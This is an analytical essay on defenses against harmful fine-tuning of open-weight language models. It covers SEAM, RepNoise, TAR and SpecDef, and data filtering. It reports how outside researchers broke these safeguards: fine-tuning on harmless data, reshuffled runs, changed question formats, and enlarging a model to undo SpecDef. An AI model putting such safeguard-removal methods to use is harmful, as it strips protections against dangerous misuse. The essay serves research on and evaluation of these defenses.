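RepNoise and TAR are anchoring defenses. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) describe in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, is a self-destruction defense. It rests on the fact that fine-tuning follows a gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful text and g_b the gradient for harmless text. If an attacker takes a step of size η against g_a, the error on harmless text changes by approximately

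−η |g_a| |g_b| cos(g_a, g_b)

When the cosine between the two gradients is positive, the attacker's step also makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model until the cosine is negative, so the same step makes the model worse at them. If both gradients have length 1, the cosine is −0.5 and the step size is 0.1, each step lowers the error on harmful text by about 0.1 and raises the error on harmless text by about 0.05.

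The full objective adds two terms. One makes the model bad at predicting harmful answers from the start, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse, and without it the model's general scores fell almost to chance. The term that opposes the gradients roughly tripled the time to train the defense.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama-2-7B, their main model, the defense lowered the average score on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 percent before any attack. They also built the defense using seven categories of harmful text and attacked the model with seven others. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 77.5 and left its general score at 48.9. The same attack left the model with SEAM at a harmfulness score of zero and a general score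 of 26.6, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

The researchers counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score was above 10 and its general score above 30. No attack in their main series achieved both, but the weakest attack with the seven unfamiliar categories narrowly did. After that attack, the model with SEAM had a harmfulness score of 11.7 and a general score of 49.7, while the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into harmless ones, the model with SEAM kept its general ability and its harmfulness score rose from 3.8 to 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues left very large models for later work, along with attackers who train for a specific harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities, as a real attacker would want to do.

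### The same attacks, run again

The 2025 re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues is the best-known outside test of RepNoise and TAR. Qi had also led the study of shallow refusals, and co-author Peter Henderson had helped propose self-destructing models in 2023. They downloaded the defended models that the inventors had released and attacked them with the inventors' own code and settings. Their only deliberate changes were to randomly shuffle the training examples and run each attack five times.

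Before any attack, TAR's model scored about 25 percent on the biosecurity questions, as its inventors had reported. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the inventors' attacks. In the original tests, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45 percent. In the new runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60 percent, close to the original Llama model's score. RepNoise did no better. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defense.

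The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were not wrong, but they came from too few runs. The average run is not a fair measure of resistance to fine-tuning, because an attacker needs only one successful run and can discard the others.

Attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training program with a widely used one. They found that 75.3 percent of RepNoise's test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so success on those questions is weak evidence that the defense would work on harmful requests in general.

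TAR's headline result had a further problem. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 28 adversaries and up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and its main table gave the average result. But in biosecurity, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of attack on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used the cheap kind of fine-tuning that both teams found largely broke the defense. Suppose 26 attacks leave the score at 25 percent and two raise it to 65 percent. The average is

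(26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 28 percent

which looks like almost perfect protection. Adding ten more variants of an attack that fails would make the average look even better, though the attacker would still choose one of the two that work. Tamirisa and colleagues' current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. It still averages the attacks, but it also shows each result separately, so a reader can find the failures.

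### Hidden knowledge

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the defended models on text that contained nothing the models were supposed to have forgotten. With RepNoise, 100 harmless questions and answers were enough to bring back most of the harmful behavior. With TAR, training on biology text whose content the model was meant to retain largely restored its score on the biosecurity questions.

If training on data that doesn't contain the supposedly removed information brings it back, the model must have had it all along. Qi and colleagues conclude that both methods had made the information hard to reach but hadn't removed it, although both papers describe their methods in terms of removal and unlearning. TAR, for example, seemed to work partly by making an attacker's training unstable in its first steps, which obstructs some attacks without deleting the information.

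The evidence is stronger for RepNoise than for TAR. Harmless questions and answers cannot teach a model to give harmful answers, although the researchers chose these 100 from kinds that earlier studies had found to erode safety. In TAR's case, the biosecurity test measures knowledge related to weapons rather than knowledge of weapons, so relearning general biology may account for some of the improvement. But even without retraining, an initial version of TAR's model got more than 45 percent of the questions right when Qi and colleagues asked them in its normal chat format and read its full answers.

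*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even truly deleting knowledge from a model might not prevent fine-tuning from restoring it, because a model that lacks certain facts can still have related knowledge that makes them easy to learn. A low test score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, has it in a form that the test does not reach, or can no longer follow the test's instructions.

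### Longer attacks and more defenses

Later studies have tested many more defenses. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to see what happens if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They ran the same harmful fine-tuning at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. A judging program scored how useful each answer was for the harmful request, from 0 to 1. Harmfulness scores rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest attack brought the six defended models to between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

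According to the researchers, this happens because each defense protects the model near its released weights or against a short simulated attack. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from that starting point, and nothing can prevent this after release. The developer could train the defense for longer but must eventually publish the model, and the attacker then decides how long to fine-tune it.

Some of these attacks also damaged the models. On Qwen3-8B, a defense called VAA did not keep harmfulness down, but the strongest attack reduced the model's general score from 0.455 to 0.255. With another defense, CTRAP, on Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while the general score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with a general score of 0.425, against 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. Each run used a single random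 seed, and Qi and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely too much on any one run.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test for comparing models and defenses fairly. They ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defenses. The test covers nine kinds of tampering: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning that a careless user might do, six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, and one attack that alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

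For each combination of model and type of tampering, the program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, some results would overstate the danger. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59 percent to 18 percent on that test under the most harmful settings, and a model that weak may not be very useful.

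All 21 models had at least one serious weakness, with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The malicious fine-tuning methods scored similarly, averaging from 0.76 to 0.84. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with jailbreak prompting tricks, usually scored highest. Altering the representations had a milder effect on the larger models. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, but much less. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

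Of the five defended versions, TAR had the lowest (best) worst-case score, 0.12 below the undefended model's. But its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was only about 18 percent, against about 45 percent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A defense called CRL did not reduce the model's general ability. It lowered the harm score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference against malicious tampering.

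Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models. On the two models trained to follow instructions, four defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the score under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not help the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models barely able to answer general questions, yet most of the harmful behavior survived. Most of this evidence comes from small models, but in preliminary tests, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

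Neither study included SEAM, so the evidence that it resists fine-tuning comes mainly from its inventors' own tests. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that changes that require no training can also defeat SEAM and TAR. It proposes a partial remedy called ART, which simulates one such change while building the defense and can be added to TAR.

### What the defenders can still claim

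The RepNoise and TAR papers claim resistance only to fine-tuning, and both name kinds of fine-tuning that got through. Qi and colleagues accept that a limited claim can be useful if it is precise, and they compare it to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 safe has to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough. Nobody can yet rate a defended model as clearly, because small changes in the attack alter the result so much.

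A defense that fails against a determined attacker may still make him work harder. Hossain and colleagues tested this by tuning two defenses to resist a much weaker attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data. Booster reduced the harmfulness score of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B still scored 0.41. A version of TAR reduced the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82. An attacker with his own copy of the model has little reason to choose the weak attack, so these gains mainly help against people who have limited skill or are not attacking at all.

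At present, these defenses are probably most useful for preventing accidental damage to a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model and one with SEAM on 2,000 requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless. In a separate test with unsafe requests, the ordinary model's refusal rate fell from 100 percent before this training to 90 percent afterwards, while the SEAM model's fell from 100 to 98 percent. The SEAM model also wrongly refused fewer safe requests than the ordinary model, both before and after the training. The chess club could train such a model on its annotated games with less risk of undoing the developer's safeguards.

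Developers of these defenses can also fix the faults that outsiders find, sometimes with side effects. The second version of TAR's model no longer revealed answers when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions, but it responded badly to harmless questions about biology. Tamirisa and colleagues report that they could patch particular weaknesses by adding the relevant attacks to the training, but developers can do this only before they release a model.

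Developers therefore need to find the faults before they publish. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing every model against changes to its prompts, internal representations and weights before release. But Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning beforehand.

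## What a guarantee of tamper resistance can mean

The TAR and RepNoise papers described their experiments accurately, yet other researchers broke both defenses by running the same attacks again. A record of failed attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that future attacks will fail.

### Four claims about one safeguard

A developer who has trained a chess model never to reveal the Budapest Gambit could make four different claims about that safeguard.

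| Claim | In the chess case | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It survived the tests we ran | We fine-tuned the model in 28 ways and it never gave the moves | Only a mistake in the tests |
| Removal costs at least X for a named class of attacker | Someone with one graphics processor and public tools needs at least $5,000 | One cheaper success by such a person |
| A theorem holds under stated assumptions | An attacker who trains by following the gradient needs at least a million steps | Only a mistake in the proof |
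| No attacker can remove it | Nobody will ever get the moves out of this model | One success by anyone, at any price |

A claim about past tests is the easiest to support, but it commits the developer to very little, because it stays true after someone else breaks the model. A theorem can also stay true and become useless. If the proof covers only attackers who follow the gradient, an attacker may still break the safeguard with another method. Casper and colleagues' survey rules out the claim that no attacker can remove a safeguard.

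A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know the removal cost, which is hard to establish. If someone restores the moves for $300, removal costs at most $300. Failed attacks don't establish a minimum, because even after twenty failures at $5,000 each, the twenty-first attempt might succeed for $50. To defend a minimum cost, the developer has to make a claim about attacks that nobody has tried, either by assuming limits on the attacker's tools or by proving something about all possible attacks.

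### Fifteen minutes with ordinary tools

*Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that safes differ in how long a break-in should take, what equipment it requires and what evidence it leaves. Manufacturers don't claim that nobody can open their safes. In the test for the TL-15 rating, technicians may use hand tools, picks, grinders, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. The 15-minute clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, so a test can take hours. The safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it, which makes it harder for a thief to take it home and work on it there, as an attacker can with a downloaded open-weight model.

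The rating's gaps are explicit. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), the American standard that defines it, lists TL-15 among the classes that testers attack only at the door and front face. A buyer concerned about the back can pay for a class that covers all six sides. Buyers can also ask for different times against different attacks. The 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, the US rule for storing narcotics and other tightly controlled drugs, requires a safe or steel cabinet that resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, entry that leaves no trace for 30 man-minutes, and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours.

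Blaze warns that even these ratings are not strict bounds. A safe could take less time to open than its rating if someone invents a better tool after the test, but it usually takes longer, because the testers work in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market. A government container rated at zero minutes against force can take an hour or more to open in practice. He considers the ratings useful mainly for comparing safes, and as rough minimums only until burglars' tools improve.

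An exact number can also measure the wrong thing. American standards require the most common type of safe lock to have at least a million combinations. But the dial may accept numbers slightly off the right one, and the last number usually can't come from the whole dial, so as few as 51,200 combinations may be effectively distinct. Some manufacturers also advise against combinations that don't look random, and Blaze calculates that a customer who follows this advice may be choosing from only 22,330. Similarly, 20 of TAR's 28 simulated adversaries were variants of one attack, so the total overstates how many different attacks they represent.

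A similar rating for AI models would have to specify the kinds of tampering, the number of attempts, the budget and the result that counts as a break. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench already defines most of this. A developer could then promise, for example, that no attempt within those limits raises the harmfulness score above 0.2. None of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested would have qualified for that rating.

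Such a rating deserves less trust than a safe's for two reasons. First, engineers understand how steel behaves under a drill, but the effect of fine-tuning on a safeguard is harder to predict. Shuffling the training examples was enough to change the outcome of attacks on TAR. Second, a 15-minute delay is useful for a safe because an alarm can bring the police in ten. No one would interrupt a person fine-tuning a model at home, so the rating would have to measure the money, data or skill an attack requires.

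Mass-produced safes have another weakness that models share. Many contain relockers, devices that jam the bolts when they detect an attack. According to Blaze, an expert can predict where the relockers are in a common model and avoid them, so some expensive safes have them in random places that differ from one safe to the next. Every downloaded copy of an open-weight model is identical, so it lacks this variation.

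### Scoring the whole attack

Most tests of tamper resistance measure a model before and after fine-tuning. They would give the same result to a safeguard that fails after 50 steps and one that fails after 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack instead, and combine the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

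Safety is the share of WMDP's biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong after t steps. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The integral is the area under the curve of their product. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages of that product over the length of the attack.

Suppose two defended models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and the attack eventually lowers the safety of both from 0.75 to 0.3. The product of capability and safety then falls from 0.45 to 0.18. If safety drops after 400 of the 500 steps, the score is (400 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.18) / 500, or about 0.40. If it drops after 50 steps, the score is about 0.21.

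Multiplying safety by capability at every step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe and capable at different times. For example, a model might know nothing during the first half of the attack and everything, including the dangerous parts, during the second half. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, and the product of those averages would be 0.25. But one of the two would be zero at every moment, so the integral of their product would be zero.

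Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models, three of which had built-in defenses. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, though it has no special defense against tampering. A version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, a defense that disturbs the model's internal states during training, scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. That lead is too small to mean much, since changing one routine training setting moved the ordinary model's score by 0.022.

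TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the accompanying text. Its high average safety score, 0.917, means that the model answered only about 8 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly, when random guessing would get 25 percent. It was probably failing to give usable answers at all, which fits its average capability of 0.144.

The measure has limits as a guarantee. It scores a model's level of safety and capability even if there was never a safeguard to remove, which helps explain how an undefended model could win. Each test also used only 100 questions. More importantly, the integral averages over the whole attack, while an attacker can save the model at every stage and keep the version most useful to him. The curve is more informative than a single final measurement for a developer comparing two defenses, but the effort needed to remove a safeguard depends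 on the curve's worst point.

### Why no method can hide every program

Unlike tests, a proof could cover attacks that nobody has tried. The most ambitious goal would be obfuscation, which in cryptography means scrambling a program so thoroughly that its owner can run it but learn nothing from its code. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defined this precisely and proved that no method can achieve it for all programs.

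Under their definition, the scrambled program O(P) must do the same thing as the original program P and must not be unreasonably larger or slower. Having its code must also be no more useful than having a sealed box that takes inputs and returns outputs. For anyone A who studies the code to answer a yes-or-no question about P, there has to be someone S who can answer it almost as well using only the box:

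| Pr [A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr [S with the box = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount

Both must work within a reasonable amount of computing time, since unlimited time would allow S to try every input.

The counterexample uses two programs. The lock program contains two secret numbers, a and b. It returns b if the input is a, and 0 for any other input. The tester program takes another program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

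Someone who has the code of both programs can run the tester on the lock's code and get 1. Scrambling the code makes no difference, because the scrambled lock must still behave the same way. Someone who has only the two sealed boxes has no code to give the tester. He could try to guess a, but if it is a 128-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion guesses a second would take around 10²² years. In practice, he can't tell the lock from a program that always returns 0. Any scrambled version of the code therefore still reveals something that the box hides. With more work, Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one and concluded that no obfuscator can protect it.

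The example is artificial, and the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Some programs can still be hidden well. A password check, for example, can store a scrambled version of the password. But restricting the method to useful kinds of program doesn't avoid the problem, because Barak and colleagues showed that if secure encryption and signature schemes exist, some of them cannot be obfuscated in this sense. The theorem doesn't settle whether anyone could obfuscate a language model.

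### Hidden code that its owner can still use

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers have since found ways to do this under assumptions many of them consider plausible, but these methods are far too slow for a program the size of a language model.

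This weaker kind of obfuscation could still protect a secret. Suppose one chess program stores the moves of the Budapest Gambit but never outputs them, and another program of the same length never contained them. The two programs behave identically, so nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. Nobody can therefore extract the moves from the scrambled version of the first program, because doing so would distinguish it from the second.

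However, this guarantee applies only if the two programs agree on every possible input. A model that refuses 99.99 percent of the time would not qualify. On the remaining inputs it behaves differently from a model that doesn't know the moves, and those are the inputs an attacker looks for.

Obfuscation also limits only what people can learn from a program. The owner can still choose every input, run the program as often as he likes, or put another program in front of it or behind it. If the scrambled program is an ordinary language model that continues any text, he can give it a reasoning prefill. A developer could scramble the model together with its chat format and filters, so that the owner could only ask questions. The download would then resemble a hosted model, but without a provider to notice repeated attempts or ban anyone. Because the weights would be unreadable, nobody could fine-tune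 the model in the usual way, and honest users would lose much of their reason for choosing an open-weight model.

### Ciphers that attackers can take apart

Companies that protect films and mobile payments need something like obfuscation before theory can provide it, so they use white-box cryptography. This builds a secret key into a cipher program in a way meant to stop whoever has the program from extracting the key. The software players for encrypted discs failed at this task. Nobody has proved any practical design secure.

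The WhibOx contests test these designs in public. Designers submit programs with a hidden key, and anyone may try to recover the key. The first contest, in 2017, used AES, a common encryption standard, with a 128-bit key. Attackers broke all 94 submissions, with 877 breaks in total, and 86 percent of the programs lasted less than a day.

Designers did better in 2019, when some programs survived every attack in a contest that lasted about five months. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg won the designers' category with more than four times the runner-up's score. The organizers changed the target for the 2021 and 2024 WhibOx contests, asking for programs that sign messages with a hidden key.

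A program that survived for five months supports a claim about past tests. That claim is stronger than most defenses of AI models can support, because the attackers were strangers trying to win, not the program's designers. The designers also had an easier job than an AI developer, since they had to hide a 16-byte key in a program they could make as confusing as they liked within the rules. Even if they succeed, the program's owner can often do without the key by copying the whole program and using it to decrypt whatever it was built to decrypt.

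### Why steep curvature slows training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to prove a result about fine-tuning itself. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, and the paper states that no existing defense of this kind has a theoretical guarantee. It treats tamper resistance as the problem of how a developer can change a model once, before release, so that any later fine-tuning takes as many steps as possible.

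The size of each fine-tuning step depends on the learning rate η. If the error along one direction is ½Lx², where L is the curvature and x the distance from the lowest point, each step changes x to

(1 − ηL) x

If the learning rate η times the curvature L is greater than 2, every step overshoots the lowest point and lands further from it than it started, so training diverges. Steeper curvature therefore forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate. This slows training only if some directions are less steep than others, because the attacker usually has to use the same rate for all of them.

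Suppose there are two directions, a steep one with curvature 100 and a gentle one with curvature 1. A safe learning rate is 1/100, so each step covers 1 percent of the remaining distance in the gentle direction. Covering 99 percent of the starting distance takes about 460 steps. If the defender raises the steep curvature to 10,000, the same progress takes about 46,000 steps.

Rosati and colleagues rely on two established results about this effect. For the best possible method of its type, on a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface, the number of steps k that guarantees an error within ε of the minimum is

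k ≥ √(2Ld² / ε) − 1

where d is the distance to the best weights. Raising L a hundredfold raises k about tenfold. For ordinary gradient descent on less convenient surfaces, they use a formula in which k grows with the square of L. Both formulas describe the hardest problems with a given curvature, so a particular fine-tuning run could finish sooner.

The researchers turned to curvature after finding problems with other ways to slow an attacker down. A developer could try to trap the attacker's training in a bad local minimum, but these are rare in large networks, hard to find in advance and easy to escape with some added randomness. Moving the model further from harmful weights hasn't worked well either, because a pre-trained model is already close to good weights for most tasks.

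### From weights to curvature

Measuring the curvature of a model with billions of weights directly is impractical. Rosati and colleagues found a way to control it through individual layers. Consider a tiny network with three weights in a row, whose output is

f = w₃ × w₂ × w₁ × x

Differentiating by both w₁ and w₃ gives w₂ × x, which measures how much the effect of changing w₁ depends on w₃. If w₂ is a thousand times larger, this part of the curvature is too.

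In a real network, each layer is a matrix of weights, and its size in this sense is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. The full table of second derivatives is called the Hessian, H. Parts of it are products of three matrices, A × W × C, where W is one layer's weights and the others depend on the rest of the network. The paper proves that

σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

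Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, and the cosines measure how closely aligned the directions stretched by the three matrices are. Unless a cosine is zero, the defender can make the curvature as large as they like by increasing σ₁(W).

Rosati and colleagues checked this on small networks, averaging over 30 random ones. When they raised the layer's largest singular value from 10 to 1,000, the lower bound on curvature rose from 3.4 to 309 and the actual curvature rose from 7.8 to 580. The bound held in every case, at about half the actual curvature. The proof concerns the network's own curvature. In fine-tuning, this dominates the curvature of the error mainly while the model is still bad at the new task. As the attacker gets close to his goal, other terms can partly offset its effect.

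### SpecDef

The defense that follows from this, SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a large number α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. In the tiny network, the developer would multiply w₂ by 1,000 and then divide by 1,000. The model gives the same answers, but its curvature is much greater. Preparing ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds.

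The aim is to leave the attacker no usable learning rate. Training diverges if the rate is high, and if it is low enough, the changes are so small that they disappear in rounding, just as adding 0.0001 to 1 changes nothing if the computer keeps only three digits. Many language models stop learning at rates below about one millionth, so the researchers suggest starting with a multiplier of a million, though a smaller one was often enough.

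Most of the experiments changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on general tests changed by at most one point, much less than with TAR.

The main test compared SpecDef with ten earlier defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned each model on hazardous biology at five learning rates and counted the steps until it got 60 percent of WMDP's biosecurity questions right. They applied SpecDef, with a multiplier of 10,000, to a model that had already unlearned the material through a method called ELM. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled.

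| Model | Score before the attack | Lowest learning rate | Second lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 120 steps | 33 steps | 20 steps |
| RepNoise | 33% | Only 47% after 510 steps | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | 29% | Only 31% after 510 steps | 126 steps | 66 steps |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20% | Collapsed in 10 steps | Collapsed in 10 steps | Collapsed in 10 steps |

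TAR and RepNoise looked strong at the lowest learning rate and failed at the others, so the result of testing at a single rate would have depended on which rate was chosen. All the earlier methods eventually failed, including filtering the training data, although the filtered model outlasted TAR at the higher rates.

SpecDef needed a higher multiplier to protect refusals. Some harmful fine-tuning runs still succeeded with a multiplier of 10,000, and it took a multiplier of a million to make all of them collapse. A multiplier that is too low can help the attacker, because steeper curvature also makes the gradients larger. At the lowest learning rate, runs took an average of 293 steps against an undefended model but only 33 against a model defended with a multiplier of 1,000. The defended model's average harmfulness score was also slightly higher, although at least one run collapsed.

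The researchers attacked the largest model in the experiments, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b, with the kind of low-compute fine-tuning that had largely broken TAR. Without a defense, the model reached the target score in 193 to 580 steps. A multiplier of 1,000 didn't reliably prevent this, but with 10,000 every run collapsed. The researchers also attacked the 8-billion-parameter model with three training programs designed for difficult curvature, and all of these runs failed once the multiplier was high enough. SpecDef also kept fine-tuning from restoring an image generator's ability to produce nudity or the style of Van Gogh.

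SpecDef was tested against more kinds of attack than earlier defenses were, although each result comes from only three runs. However, it blocks every kind of fine-tuning, so the chess club could not train the model on its annotated games. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will block only harmful training. SpecDef also leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a reasoning prefill that worked before will still work.

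### What it costs to undo

In the second half of the paper, the researchers prove a limit on their own defense. If the defender has raised the largest singular value to M, an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger. The model then trains normally again, but each step takes more memory and computing time. To bring the value down to some tolerable level r, the attacker needs

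k = log M / log r

Suppose training works again once the multiplier is down to 10. Against a multiplier of 10⁴, a factor of k = 4 is enough, because the fourth root of 10⁴ is 10. Against 10⁸, k = 8 is enough, so making the multiplier 10,000 times larger only doubles the attacker's overhead. That overhead grows linearly with the size of the model and logarithmically with the multiplier, and each further factor of ten in the multiplier adds one to k.

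Rosati and colleagues measured the increase in model size on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters whose safeguard fails within 10 steps of fine-tuning when it has no other protection. They applied SpecDef to nearly all its layers, which increased the model to 876 million parameters. To undo SpecDef, they had to enlarge the defended model about fourfold for a multiplier of 100,000, sixfold for a million and tenfold for ten million.

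These requirements rise faster than in the simple calculation, where two more factors of ten would add only 2 to k. The researchers explain that when many layers are stretched, even moderate values multiply, so the attacker must reduce each one further. When they defended only one layer, k = 4 was enough against a multiplier of a billion.

The increases in memory and time were small in absolute terms. At the highest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An attack of 100 steps would take twelve and a half minutes instead of four and a half. The same factors would matter more on a large model. If gpt-oss-120b were eight times its size, it would need seven 80-gigabyte processors instead of one just to hold the weights, and more to train them. That might stop a hobbyist, but not a company or a state, either of which could share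 the modified model.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the effort an attack requires, so it doesn't rule out easier attacks. Rosati and colleagues doubt that much easier general attacks exist, because the simple ones they tried destroyed the model. But they acknowledge that they didn't try to disguise SpecDef, and that an attacker who recognizes it could reverse it more directly. They therefore recommend it against accidents and don't promise that it will stop determined attackers.

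### Which defenses the theorem covers

The limit applies to defenses that work by making fine-tuning slow. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under two common assumptions, a developer can make the curvature arbitrarily high only by changing the weight matrices, and the attacker they consider can undo that kind of change. The assumptions are that the inputs are bounded and that the other parts of the network, such as its activation functions, don't greatly amplify what passes through them. Most current language models roughly satisfy both.

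The paper also argues that any method that maximizes the time needed for harmful training is subject to the same attack. This claim depends partly on its case against bad valleys and greater distance, which rests on earlier studies rather than the new theorem. A defense that successfully used either route would be an exception. The argument covers TAR and RepNoise to the extent that they work by slowing the attacker, but the experiments broke both, and that result does not depend on the theorem.

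SEAM tries to make harmful training damage the model's other abilities, so it changes the result of the training as well as its speed. The theorem doesn't clearly cover that, but it gives no reason to think SEAM is safe either. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that never learned the dangerous material. Such a model may be slow to train because it has a lot to learn, and changing the shape of its weights would not supply the missing facts.

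The proof also doesn't cover attackers who can train a model from scratch or copy the model's abilities into another one by training on its answers. For guarantees against determined attackers, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to attested hardware, functional encryption, and ways of compiling a model into a form that is harder to alter. Functional encryption lets someone compute one approved function of encrypted data and learn nothing else. Attested hardware is an alternative to an open-weight release. Functional encryption and compilation would have to overcome the problems of obfuscation and still run a language model fast enough to be useful.

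## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusals doesn't help an attacker, who still has to teach it that material. Game companies use the same idea when their servers withhold an opponent's position from a player's computer. A cheater can't get that position anywhere else, but much of what a developer leaves out of a model is in scientific journals. The safeguard's value therefore depends on how much the attacker has to teach the model.

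### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, while other public studies of the time used models with fewer than 2 billion. They trained the models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data without most of the text about biological threats. The models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, so differences between them should come mainly from the missing text.

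The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labeled documents, read the remaining ones and discarded those it judged too risky.

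The "strong" version skipped the classifier and discarded every document containing two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. The "weak" version filtered the main stage the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0 percent of documents.

In a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the risky documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were risky. The strong filter therefore discards a lot of harmless biology that happens to contain the listed terms. Running both filtering stages on all the data took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

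To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP's biosecurity questions, as TAR's inventors had. They found that many of the questions could be answered correctly without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when they saw only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored the other 868 questions separately. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices together, and its answer was the choice to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

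| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biosecurity questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that are hard to guess from the choices | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent on the biosecurity questions, so the strongly filtered model showed almost no knowledge of the subject once it could no longer compare the answers. Filtering barely changed the model's general ability, while TAR had lowered its model's general knowledge score by about 10 points. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

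### Ten thousand steps of teaching

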